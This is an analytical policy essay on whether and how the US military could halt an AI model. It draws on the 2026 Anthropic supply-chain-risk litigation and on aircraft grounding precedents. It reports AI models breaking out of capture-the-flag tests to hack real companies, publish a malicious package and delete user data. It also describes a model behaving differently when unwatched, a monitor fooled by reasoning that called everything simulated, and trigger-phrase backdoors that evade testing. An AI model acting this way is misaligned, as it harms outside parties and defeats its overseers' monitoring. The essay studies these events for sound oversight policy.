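Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the designation it was meant to justify. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, supplied it while negotiating the contract.

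Michael's main claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unchallenged evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department installs it, and that the model does not change by itself. The government then dropped the claim.

The government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a malicious change. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, so it could refuse one it distrusted.

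Michael had also described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The only remaining reason was the department's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin concluded came largely from the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no proper chance to respond, and misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

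Lin had a sound legal basis for citing the department's tests, but they protect less than her judgment suggests. Testers give a model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline. A saboteur could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains some rare phrase, which testers would be very unlikely to try. For much the same reason, flying hours could not show that the Chinook's software was safe. But the problem applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it is no reason to replace Claude with one of them, although it might be a reason to use none of these models, including Claude.

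The law also required Hegseth to establish that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Militaries face the same choice with aircraft, between halting their use and restricting it. The department could, for instance, have kept the version it had already tested and refused updates. Lin found no evidence that officials had considered this or any other alternative.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the department, declining in April to suspend the designation. The judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they gave more weight to avoiding interference with how the military obtains AI during a war than to one company's financial loss.

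In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny notes that the department's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, so the evidence does not seem to have been much more substantial than in California. The two courts differed mainly in how far they would second-guess a defence secretary. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

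Katsas did identify a danger in the model itself. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This differs from the claim the government abandoned in California, because a model's training might cause it to refuse a task even if nobody at Anthropic can access it after deployment.

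A similar problem had already occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem. The government's lawyers cited the incident repeatedly in California, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national-security work and the department had tested on its own tasks. Katsas's concern is legitimate, but assessing it requires measuring how often the model refuses, and the four-page memo was no substitute for that measurement.

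On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, an industry association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

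### Was the department right to leave?

The department had a respectable reason to want another supplier. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

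The department can also argue that trust in the developer matters more when a system is opaque. An engineer can measure an F-15's longeron without trusting the manufacturer, but nobody can inspect an AI model that thoroughly, so the customer depends more on the developer's good faith. On this view, two equally opaque models can pose different risks if one developer has a stronger motive to interfere.

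Anthropic replies that it had shown no such motive, since it had stated its limits openly and had never tried to stop a military operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. A company that planned to sabotage its customer would also be unlikely to start by publicising the disagreement and offering to help the customer leave.

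Anthropic has the better argument about sabotage. It never disputed the department's freedom to buy elsewhere, where the department's argument is stronger. The lawsuits are mostly about the label and the wider ban, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The department could have stopped using Claude without imposing either one.

The department's conduct also counts against the sabotage theory. Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, yet the military left Claude in a targeting system during a war. Leaving it there would make some sense if officials feared only future versions, since an installed model does not change. But Michael's memo was mainly about interference during operations. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had also begun deploying a newer Anthropic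 model, Mythos.

### How long it took, and how little evidence it needed

The department took about seven months to remove Claude and missed its deadline by up to five weeks, even though conditions were unusually favourable. Rival models were nearly as good and improving, the supplier had offered to help, and the president had ordered the change.

Civilian agencies received the same order on the same day and acted much faster than the Defense Department. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked access to Claude on 27 February. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The civilian agencies were probably faster because they depended on Claude less, just as test pilots stopped flying the Chinook HC.2 while the squadrons, which depended on it more, kept flying. The Defense Department also had a harder technical job because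 it had built Claude into classified systems, but such integration is a large part of depending on a model.

Replacing Claude took seven months, but the department could have stopped using it much sooner. NAVAIR grounded the V-22 within a week of the Yakushima crash because it accepted doing without the aircraft. The department could likewise have told Maven's operators to stop using Claude at once and accepted slower targeting. It chose not to, which was reasonable because there was no evidence that Claude was malfunctioning. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the department would act if it thought a model was dangerous.

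The Pentagon was able to replace Claude because the department objected to one company's terms. If a doubt applied to every frontier model, the department would have to choose between using a suspect model and using none.

No one has publicly measured how the switch affected the Pentagon's work. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. That official was comparing a full commercial product with GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email, so the remark does not show how the replacement models compare with Claude. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic. He was right, since a force with several approved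 models loses much less capability when it halts one of them.

The Defense Department had far less technical evidence for removing Claude than the military had in any of the aircraft cases. Before the F-22 stand-down, engineers had spent months testing the oxygen system, and pilots had reported symptoms. When NAVAIR grounded the V-22, it had a wreck and early signs of a failed part. The Defense Department had neither a malfunction nor a failed test when it began removing Claude. By late March, after ordering the removal, it had started auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. By August, its lawyers had not claimed that the audit found any wrongdoing.

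## Who could order a halt to a military AI model

The president and the defence secretary gave the order to stop using Claude. Officials well below them can ground an aircraft for technical reasons. Pilots report faults, boards investigate accidents, and NAVAIR can withdraw a flight clearance and set terms for restoring it. US military commanders can also tell their units to stop using an AI model, and cybersecurity officials can shut down the software that contains it. But no official appears to have the job of withdrawing a model because of how it behaves.

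| In aviation | For AI models | Who holds it | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event reporting | Ordinary accident reports; no known register of strange behaviour | Each service | After the 2025 drone boat accidents |
| Investigating body | No standing body for model behaviour | Temporary teams | An audit of Anthropic's technology in 2026, looking for intrusions |
| Technical authority that can withdraw permission | Authorization to operate | One official per system | No public case over a model's behaviour |
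| Commander's stand-down | The same power | Commanders | On automated systems: Patriot, drone boats |
| Published conditions for return | None for behaviour | – | – |

### Near misses

If an AI model contributes to a death or wrecks equipment, the services' ordinary accident rules apply. Those rules are much less likely to cover a model that behaves strangely without hurting anyone. If a model recommends a school as a target and an analyst spots the mistake, the error is like a gear cracking in flight on a V-22 that still gets its crew home. Engineers could use such gear failures to estimate the risk of a crash only because someone had counted them.

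The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would create a Pentagon repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

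### The authorization to operate

The closest counterpart to a flight clearance is the authorization to operate, a named official's permission to run software on military systems. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets the rules. An earlier edition, *DoDI 8510.01* (2014), required every system to have an authorizing official, who had to be satisfied that its risk was and remained acceptable.

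An official who finds the risk unacceptable can deny authorization. CTTSO, a Pentagon office that develops counter-terrorism equipment, warns its suppliers that a denied product cannot operate until its cybersecurity weaknesses are addressed. An official can also deny authorization to a system already in use, which must then stop running. AFACPO's *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, a guide to the Air Force's process, lists events that start a new assessment, including a denial, the expiry of an old authorization, and changes that affect a system's security. On paper this works much like a grounding, since a technical official stops the whole system until its weaknesses are fixed.

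However, the criteria concern cybersecurity. The Department of Defense (2022) introduced "continuous" authorization because officials were neglecting systems after approving them, but even this newer process relies on live data about security events. A model that consistently recommended the wrong targets could meet these criteria as long as nobody had tampered with it.

Some bad behaviour is also a security problem. The contractor's Claude agent appeared to send Pentagon login details to a risky website, which would worry an authorising official whatever the reason. An official who doubted a model's alignment could therefore argue that it resembles an untrustworthy employee with network access. The argument is reasonable, but no authorising official is publicly known to have made it.

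An authorization covers a system rather than the model inside it, so if one model runs in 20 systems, as many as 20 officials might have to act. The chief information officer, who issues the framework, could direct all of them at once. That office sent the memo telling the department's components to remove Anthropic's products. Officials may also choose not to use their power. The Army's authorizing official called the NGC2 prototype "very high risk" in 2025, but testing seems to have continued.

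### The "governable" principle and Directive 3000.09

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. The last, "governable", requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This obliges engineers to build an off switch, but does not specify who should use it or how much unintended behaviour would justify using it.

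The principle also applies to weapons through Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. At the second review they check, among other things, that:

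- operators have clear procedures for switching functions off
- someone is monitoring for changes in use or surroundings that could cause failures
- tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The last requirement would be hard to meet with a frontier model. Engineers can change its instructions in minutes, but if the fault lies in the model itself, the developer may have to train a new version. If the new version's algorithm is substantially different, it can require another senior review.

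Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that engage only targets an operator has selected and supervised defences of bases against missile attack, a description that fits Patriot. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It is unclear whether any weapon has ever gone through it. A spokesperson said in 2019 that none had yet been required to, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons.

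The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may never have applied to Claude's work in Maven. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that nobody can be sure where AI agents that plan operations and advise commanders would fall. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that leads from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense, because a bad recommendation can kill people just as a badly aimed missile can. But the change would achieve less than it seems to, because the directive already classes weapons that find and rank targets for a human decision as semi-autonomous. A targeting model would therefore probably face the directive's testing rules without needing senior approval.

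The directive also deals almost entirely with approving weapons for service. It requires monitoring afterwards, and more testing if something changes, but sets out no procedure for withdrawing an approval.

America's allies have similar principles. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's governability principle is worded much like the American one. None of those phrases identifies an official who could stop a model across a whole force, though the standards may help in deciding who is to blame for a bad strike.

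### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Defense Department's secondary name. It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth may have been using "alignment" loosely, since the strategy does not define it. Taken literally, though, the instruction is to assume that C is the larger side of the inequality before anyone has estimated p.

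The strategy lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882 are department policy, so the board could apparently waive either. The authorization to operate should be harder to waive completely because it rests partly on a federal information security law. In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

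The strategy also gives the job of speeding up AI to officials responsible for checking it. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and, under Directive 3000.09, also oversees standards for safety-testing autonomous weapons. The Chief Digital and AI Office monitors AI in weapons and advises the secretary about it. It must now also track how fast AI reaches the troops and get new models into use within 30 days of their public release. The committee that reviewed the SRAM-A's safety had a similar conflict of interest.

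The strategy's passage on responsible AI rejects "ideological tuning" and suppliers' limits on lawful use, but it does not repeal the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09. This is narrower than the account in Defense One (2026), which counted "responsible AI" among the blockers to be removed under the strategy. However, the strategy also orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing AI policy into line with it, which could weaken both the principles and the directive.

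Other parts of the strategy would make a halt less disruptive. It calls for systems whose components engineers can swap quickly, and a department that can replace a model in days rather than seven months loses little by stopping one it distrusts. Officials may therefore be less inclined to doubt a model but find it easier to stop using it if they do.

President Trump added a second set of requirements on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which comes close to requiring alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The department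 and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions as well as attacks, but the published text never uses the term again. A classified annex may use it.

The memorandum's clearest provisions on removal concern companies. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Companies must not be able to disable a fielded AI system that troops depend on. This protects a unit from losing its software mid-operation, but it also means a developer who discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the department. Aircraft manufacturers are in much the same position. When HAL recommended grounding the Dhruv, the Indian forces had to decide whether to do so.

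*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution. Senator Ruben Gallego feared the opposite. In a letter that June, he questioned whether the department could properly analyse the risks of a revised Directive 3000.09 in the 90 days the memorandum allowed (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including by systems that recommend targets. The memorandum partly supports both views, since it requires controllable AI and also fewer barriers to deploying it.

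The 90 days ended on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 edition is probably still in force, along with the governable principle. The cybersecurity framework and MIL-STD-882 also seem to remain in force, except for any requirements the Barrier Removal Board waives.

### The software rule in MIL-STD-882

The standard behind the risk matrix has a separate rule for software because engineers cannot estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability, according to text quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools. Engineers still assess how severe an accident could be, but instead of estimating its probability, they assess how much control the software has over whether it happens. The two assessments give a criticality index, which sets the minimum safety work.

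If the engineers don't complete that work, the hazard gets a risk level by default. If they do complete it, they use the results to reassess the risk, as slides hosted by NDIA explain. For hazards that could kill someone, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* works out as follows:

| What the software does | Index | Required work | Risk level if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, and nobody can intervene in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests | High |
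| Acts, but independent safeguards have time to intervene; or displays information that demands immediate action | 1 | The same | High |
| Needs someone else to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without code analysis | Serious |
| Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests | Medium |
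| Has no effect on safety | 5 | None | – |

Suppose a model recommends targets to an analyst. A wrong recommendation could kill civilians or friendly troops, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the analyst and a second reviewer each check every target against separate intelligence, the model belongs in the third row. If the engineers leave the work unfinished, the risk is Serious, and a program executive officer must decide whether to accept it.

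That rating depends on the checks being independent. If the model lets the military process five times as many targets a day, as language models reportedly have, the same reviewers can give each target only a fifth as much attention. If they mostly read the model's own summary and have to act on it at once, the second row fits better, the risk is High, and the service's top acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept it. A program manager who called the model one influence among many could put it in the fourth row and accept the risk personally. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the final decision, but they had almost nothing to check the computer against.

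If the model picks targets and launches drones at them without review, it goes in the first row, and engineers must analyse the code. They can read the program that runs the model, but the model's choices come from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace those well enough to predict what it will do. By contrast, the reviewers of the Chinook's engine software had written program instructions to examine. With present methods the analysis of the model would stay incomplete, so its rating would default to High.

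A High rating doesn't halt the model, but the standard requires the program manager to either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Nobody knows how to do the missing analysis, so the manager would have to seek acceptance, which requires the acquisition executive's signature and the users' agreement. The manager could also redesign the system so that a person with independent information must approve each launch. That would move the model to the third row, where the standard does not require code analysis.

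## Whether unverified alignment could meet the threshold

The software rule in MIL-STD-882 can require an official to sign for an unverified model, but it can't stop anyone from using the model. To order a halt, an official would have to decide that the evidence against the model outweighed the harm of losing its use. In earlier cases, officials based decisions to order or refuse a halt on four kinds of evidence: an accident traced to a part, a cluster of unexplained events, an analysis of how bad an accident could be, and missing verification. By late 2026, some evidence of each kind existed for frontier models, most of it from a series of break-ins during security tests.

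### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Moyo (2026) reports in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. In August it found a fourth case, from January. Meta and Google then confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

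The Claude cases are the best documented, thanks to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. One outside company built all the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in released products.

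- Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
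- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated party's system, then concluded that the system was real and stopped. This was partly luck, because when researchers re-ran the model from that point, it backed off only about one time in 18.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the test software had a fault that prevented it from quitting, and it ended up breaking into someone else's machine.

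Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but later called the behaviour misaligned. The main evidence concerns Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real in its written reasoning.

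Researchers also replayed the run with extra signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then wrote more often that its target might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. A model that was only confused should have changed course as the evidence improved, so Anthropic's second interpretation is more convincing than its first.

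### Who stopped using what

Anthropic's response looked much like a grounding. It paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It resumed after adding software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and setting rules for outside testers. At the end of August, some training exercises were still waiting for a manual review. Like NAVAIR with the V-22, Anthropic restarted without finding a root cause. But it had paused only tests and training, and some partners could still use Mythos 5 itself without the hacking filters.

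No defence user is publicly known to have paused or restricted a model because of the break-ins. The Pentagon was already removing Claude for other reasons, so its treatment of the other developers is more informative. On 31 August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, where Google's Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had made its disclosure the month before.

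That decision is more defensible than it sounds. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that it followed months of security testing and covers only unclassified work. A model that drafts travel forms has few chances to break into anything. But the department was moving its classified work to OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same months, and it has not said publicly whether the break-ins affected those plans.

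The US government had already shown in June that it could get a frontier model switched off. Within four days of the release of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them and Anthropic disabled both for every customer, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

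Access returned in stages. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some "trusted" American firms got Mythos back after two weeks. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls. The episode lasted about three weeks. It is a precedent for how fast a halt can happen, but it offers little evidence about whether doubts over alignment would cause one, because officials were worried about what people might do with the models.

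### What alignment tests can establish

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the set limits. In one it has since built, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

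The results are hard to interpret because models can often recognise a test. In this exercise, recognising it seems to have made them behave worse. Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The environment was fake, so testers can't easily tell whether the same model would attack a real company. The more usual worry, which Anthropic also raises, is that models may learn to recognise evaluations and behave well only then.

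Mythos 5 has already shown a small sign of responding to being watched. Researchers interrupted replays of its run to ask whether it might be doing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. The difference shows that the model's answers depend partly on who it expects to read them, which makes an interview a poor way to clear it for use, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding a plan.

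Monitoring has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Independent checks were limited. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) concluded that these tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

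METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but a defence official still can't check the conclusions. METR has also agreed to investigate the break-ins independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

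Once researchers know what failure to look for, they can now measure it and see whether a new model is better. In exercises that tempted models to break out of a closed environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results are useful for tracking a known fault, but they can't verify alignment, because the next serious fault may appear in conditions nobody has thought to test, as this one did.

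### The four grounds applied to AI

NAVAIR grounded the V-22 after accident investigators found signs that a component had failed. The AI equivalent would be a harmful act by a model in military use that investigators traced to something in the model's training.

Anthropic came fairly close to this with Mythos 5. It trained two versions, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored models for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where lower is better. A version trained with more of the exercises averaged 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model.

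That is more than the Air Force knew about the F-22 when it resumed flying. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and nobody can replace a piece of a model's training the way a mechanic replaces a gearbox. The larger obstacle to a halt is that all of this happened in tests, and investigators have traced no publicly known military accident to a frontier model's alignment.

Four Claude incidents, along with those at OpenAI, Meta and Google, look similar to the run of unexplained symptoms that grounded the F-22. But the Claude incidents all came from one company's misconfigured exercises. The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there.

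A commander would give more weight to a cluster of reports from the force's own operations, such as several analysts saying that a model kept explaining away evidence that a target was civilian. No known system collects such reports. Anthropic's experience suggests that even serious events can go unnoticed without one. Its January incident went undiscovered until August, although the logs recorded everything the model had done.

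The Defense Department took the SRAM-A missile off alert because analysis showed that a fire might cause severe harm. To justify withdrawing an AI model on similar grounds, engineers would have to show that it could cause severe harm with the access it has if it turned out to be misaligned.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's ordinary models never did. Like the burnt weapon parts that Sandia's engineers took to their briefings, the experiment shows one way a system could become dangerous. It doesn't show that any model in service has become dangerous, or how likely that is.

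Outside reviewers have so far been reassuring about the worst outcomes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. The SRAM-A halt required three laboratory directors to tell the Senate that the missile should come off alert. The closest AI equivalent is Amodei's advice that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the department responded by replacing the supplier.

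Missing verification is the ground for withdrawal that best fits the evidence. Britain kept the Chinook HC.3 out of service because nobody could show that its software was safe, and nobody can show that a frontier model is aligned either. Anthropic itself says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem.

The same argument counts against every frontier model. An official who applied it consistently would have to stop using all of them until researchers solved a problem that has no known solution. The ministry, by contrast, could buy a different cockpit for the HC.3. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also steers officials away from withdrawing models.

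### How a model differs from an aircraft

Some of the differences make a halt more likely. All copies of a model share the same faults, so one bad incident is evidence about every copy in service. No inspection could separate good copies of Mythos 5 from bad ones, as inspections did with the F-15s. A fault could also show up in many places on the same day and so do more harm than a single accident.

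A faulty model may also harm people other than its operators. An F-22 pilot who reported symptoms was trying to avoid dying. An analyst who accepts a bad target from a model is in no physical danger, and the people who are in danger can't report the fault. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the people harmed were users of a company that had no connection to the test. So a force may get fewer complaints about a dangerous model than about a dangerous aircraft, even if the model does more damage.

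Other differences make a halt shorter or less necessary. Investigators can restart a model from any point in its log, change one detail and see what it does. V-22 investigators could not do this with the Yakushima flight. Anthropic used this method to show that Opus 4.7 responded to signs of whether it had permission. In replays, the model acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time. When researchers added a notice saying access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23 per cent, and an explicit order from the operator reduced it to zero.

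A replay is imperfect because it starts with a history of bad behaviour that the model may simply continue. Developers may also be unable to see logs from classified systems. Still, Anthropic published a detailed analysis about six weeks after its first disclosure, whereas the Air Force took more than a year to explain the F-22's problems.

A better model may also arrive before an inquiry ends. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and by September had Mythos 5.1 to compare it with. A force could then end a grounding by installing the successor without repairing the original. But the successor is a new system with no record of its own. When researchers put Opus 5 in the research model's position just before that model first attacked outsiders, Opus 5 almost never held back, though it did much better in the other replays.

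The hardest difference to deal with is that there is no agreed baseline rate of incidents. The figure depends enormously on which runs one counts:

| What one counts | Rate of serious incidents |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | One in 69 million |
| The 141,006 runs in the first review | One in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise | Four in five |

The first two rates count runs in which Claude broke into a real system: seven in the widest search and six in the first review, since Opus 4.7 did it four times. The last rate counts severely harmful acts in a simulation. These rates are correct, but a commander needs to know how often the model would do serious harm in the command's own work.

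Aircraft engineers struggle to get enough flying hours to apply the 3/n rule. AI developers have hundreds of millions of trials, but very few resemble the situation in which the model might fail.

### A worked halt decision

Even without a reliable rate, the halt inequality shows which quantities matter. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a force uses a model to recommend 500 targets a day, and an inquiry into its alignment would take 60 days. The exposure, h, is 30,000 recommendations. Measure harm in wrongful strikes, so that m is 1. If the model is well aligned, its ordinary mistakes get past the reviewers and cause a wrongful strike once per million recommendations. If it is misaligned, the rate is one per 5,000. These are the same two rates as in the earlier aircraft example. If q is the chance that the model is misaligned, then

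p = (1 − q) × 1/1,000,000 + q × 1/5,000

The harm from a halt, C, depends on what the force can use instead. For illustration, C might be 0.05 wrongful strikes if a trustworthy second model is ready, 0.5 if analysts have to work by hand, and 5 if the force is at war and has no adequate substitute.

| Chance of misalignment (q) | Expected wrongful strikes in 60 days | Second model ready (C = 0.05) | Work by hand (C = 0.5) | No substitute (C = 5) |
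|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 1% | 0.09 | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| 10% | 0.63 | Halt | Halt | Continue |
| 50% | 3.0 | Halt | Halt | Continue |

The tipping points are about 0.3, 8 and 83 per cent. A force with a good substitute should therefore stop using the model on a faint suspicion of misalignment, while a force with no substitute should keep using it even if it is more likely misaligned than not. That last result is uncomfortable, but it follows from assuming that going without the model is as bad as five wrongful strikes. If the result seems absurd, that assumption is probably the first one to question.

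How often a misaligned model causes a wrongful strike matters just as much. If it did so once per 500 recommendations instead of once per 5,000, the tipping point with no substitute would fall from 83 per cent to about 8 per cent. Nobody knows this rate, and it may not be steady, because a model that behaves well while people are checking it could do no harm for months and then a great deal at once.

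The "second model ready" column also applies only if the second model is not under the same doubt. If it is just as likely to be misaligned, switching loses 0.05 without reducing the risk. So if the doubt covers all frontier models, only the other two columns apply.

A halt can also be too slow to be useful. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and a force that took that long to stop using a suspect model would still be running it when the 60-day inquiry ended.

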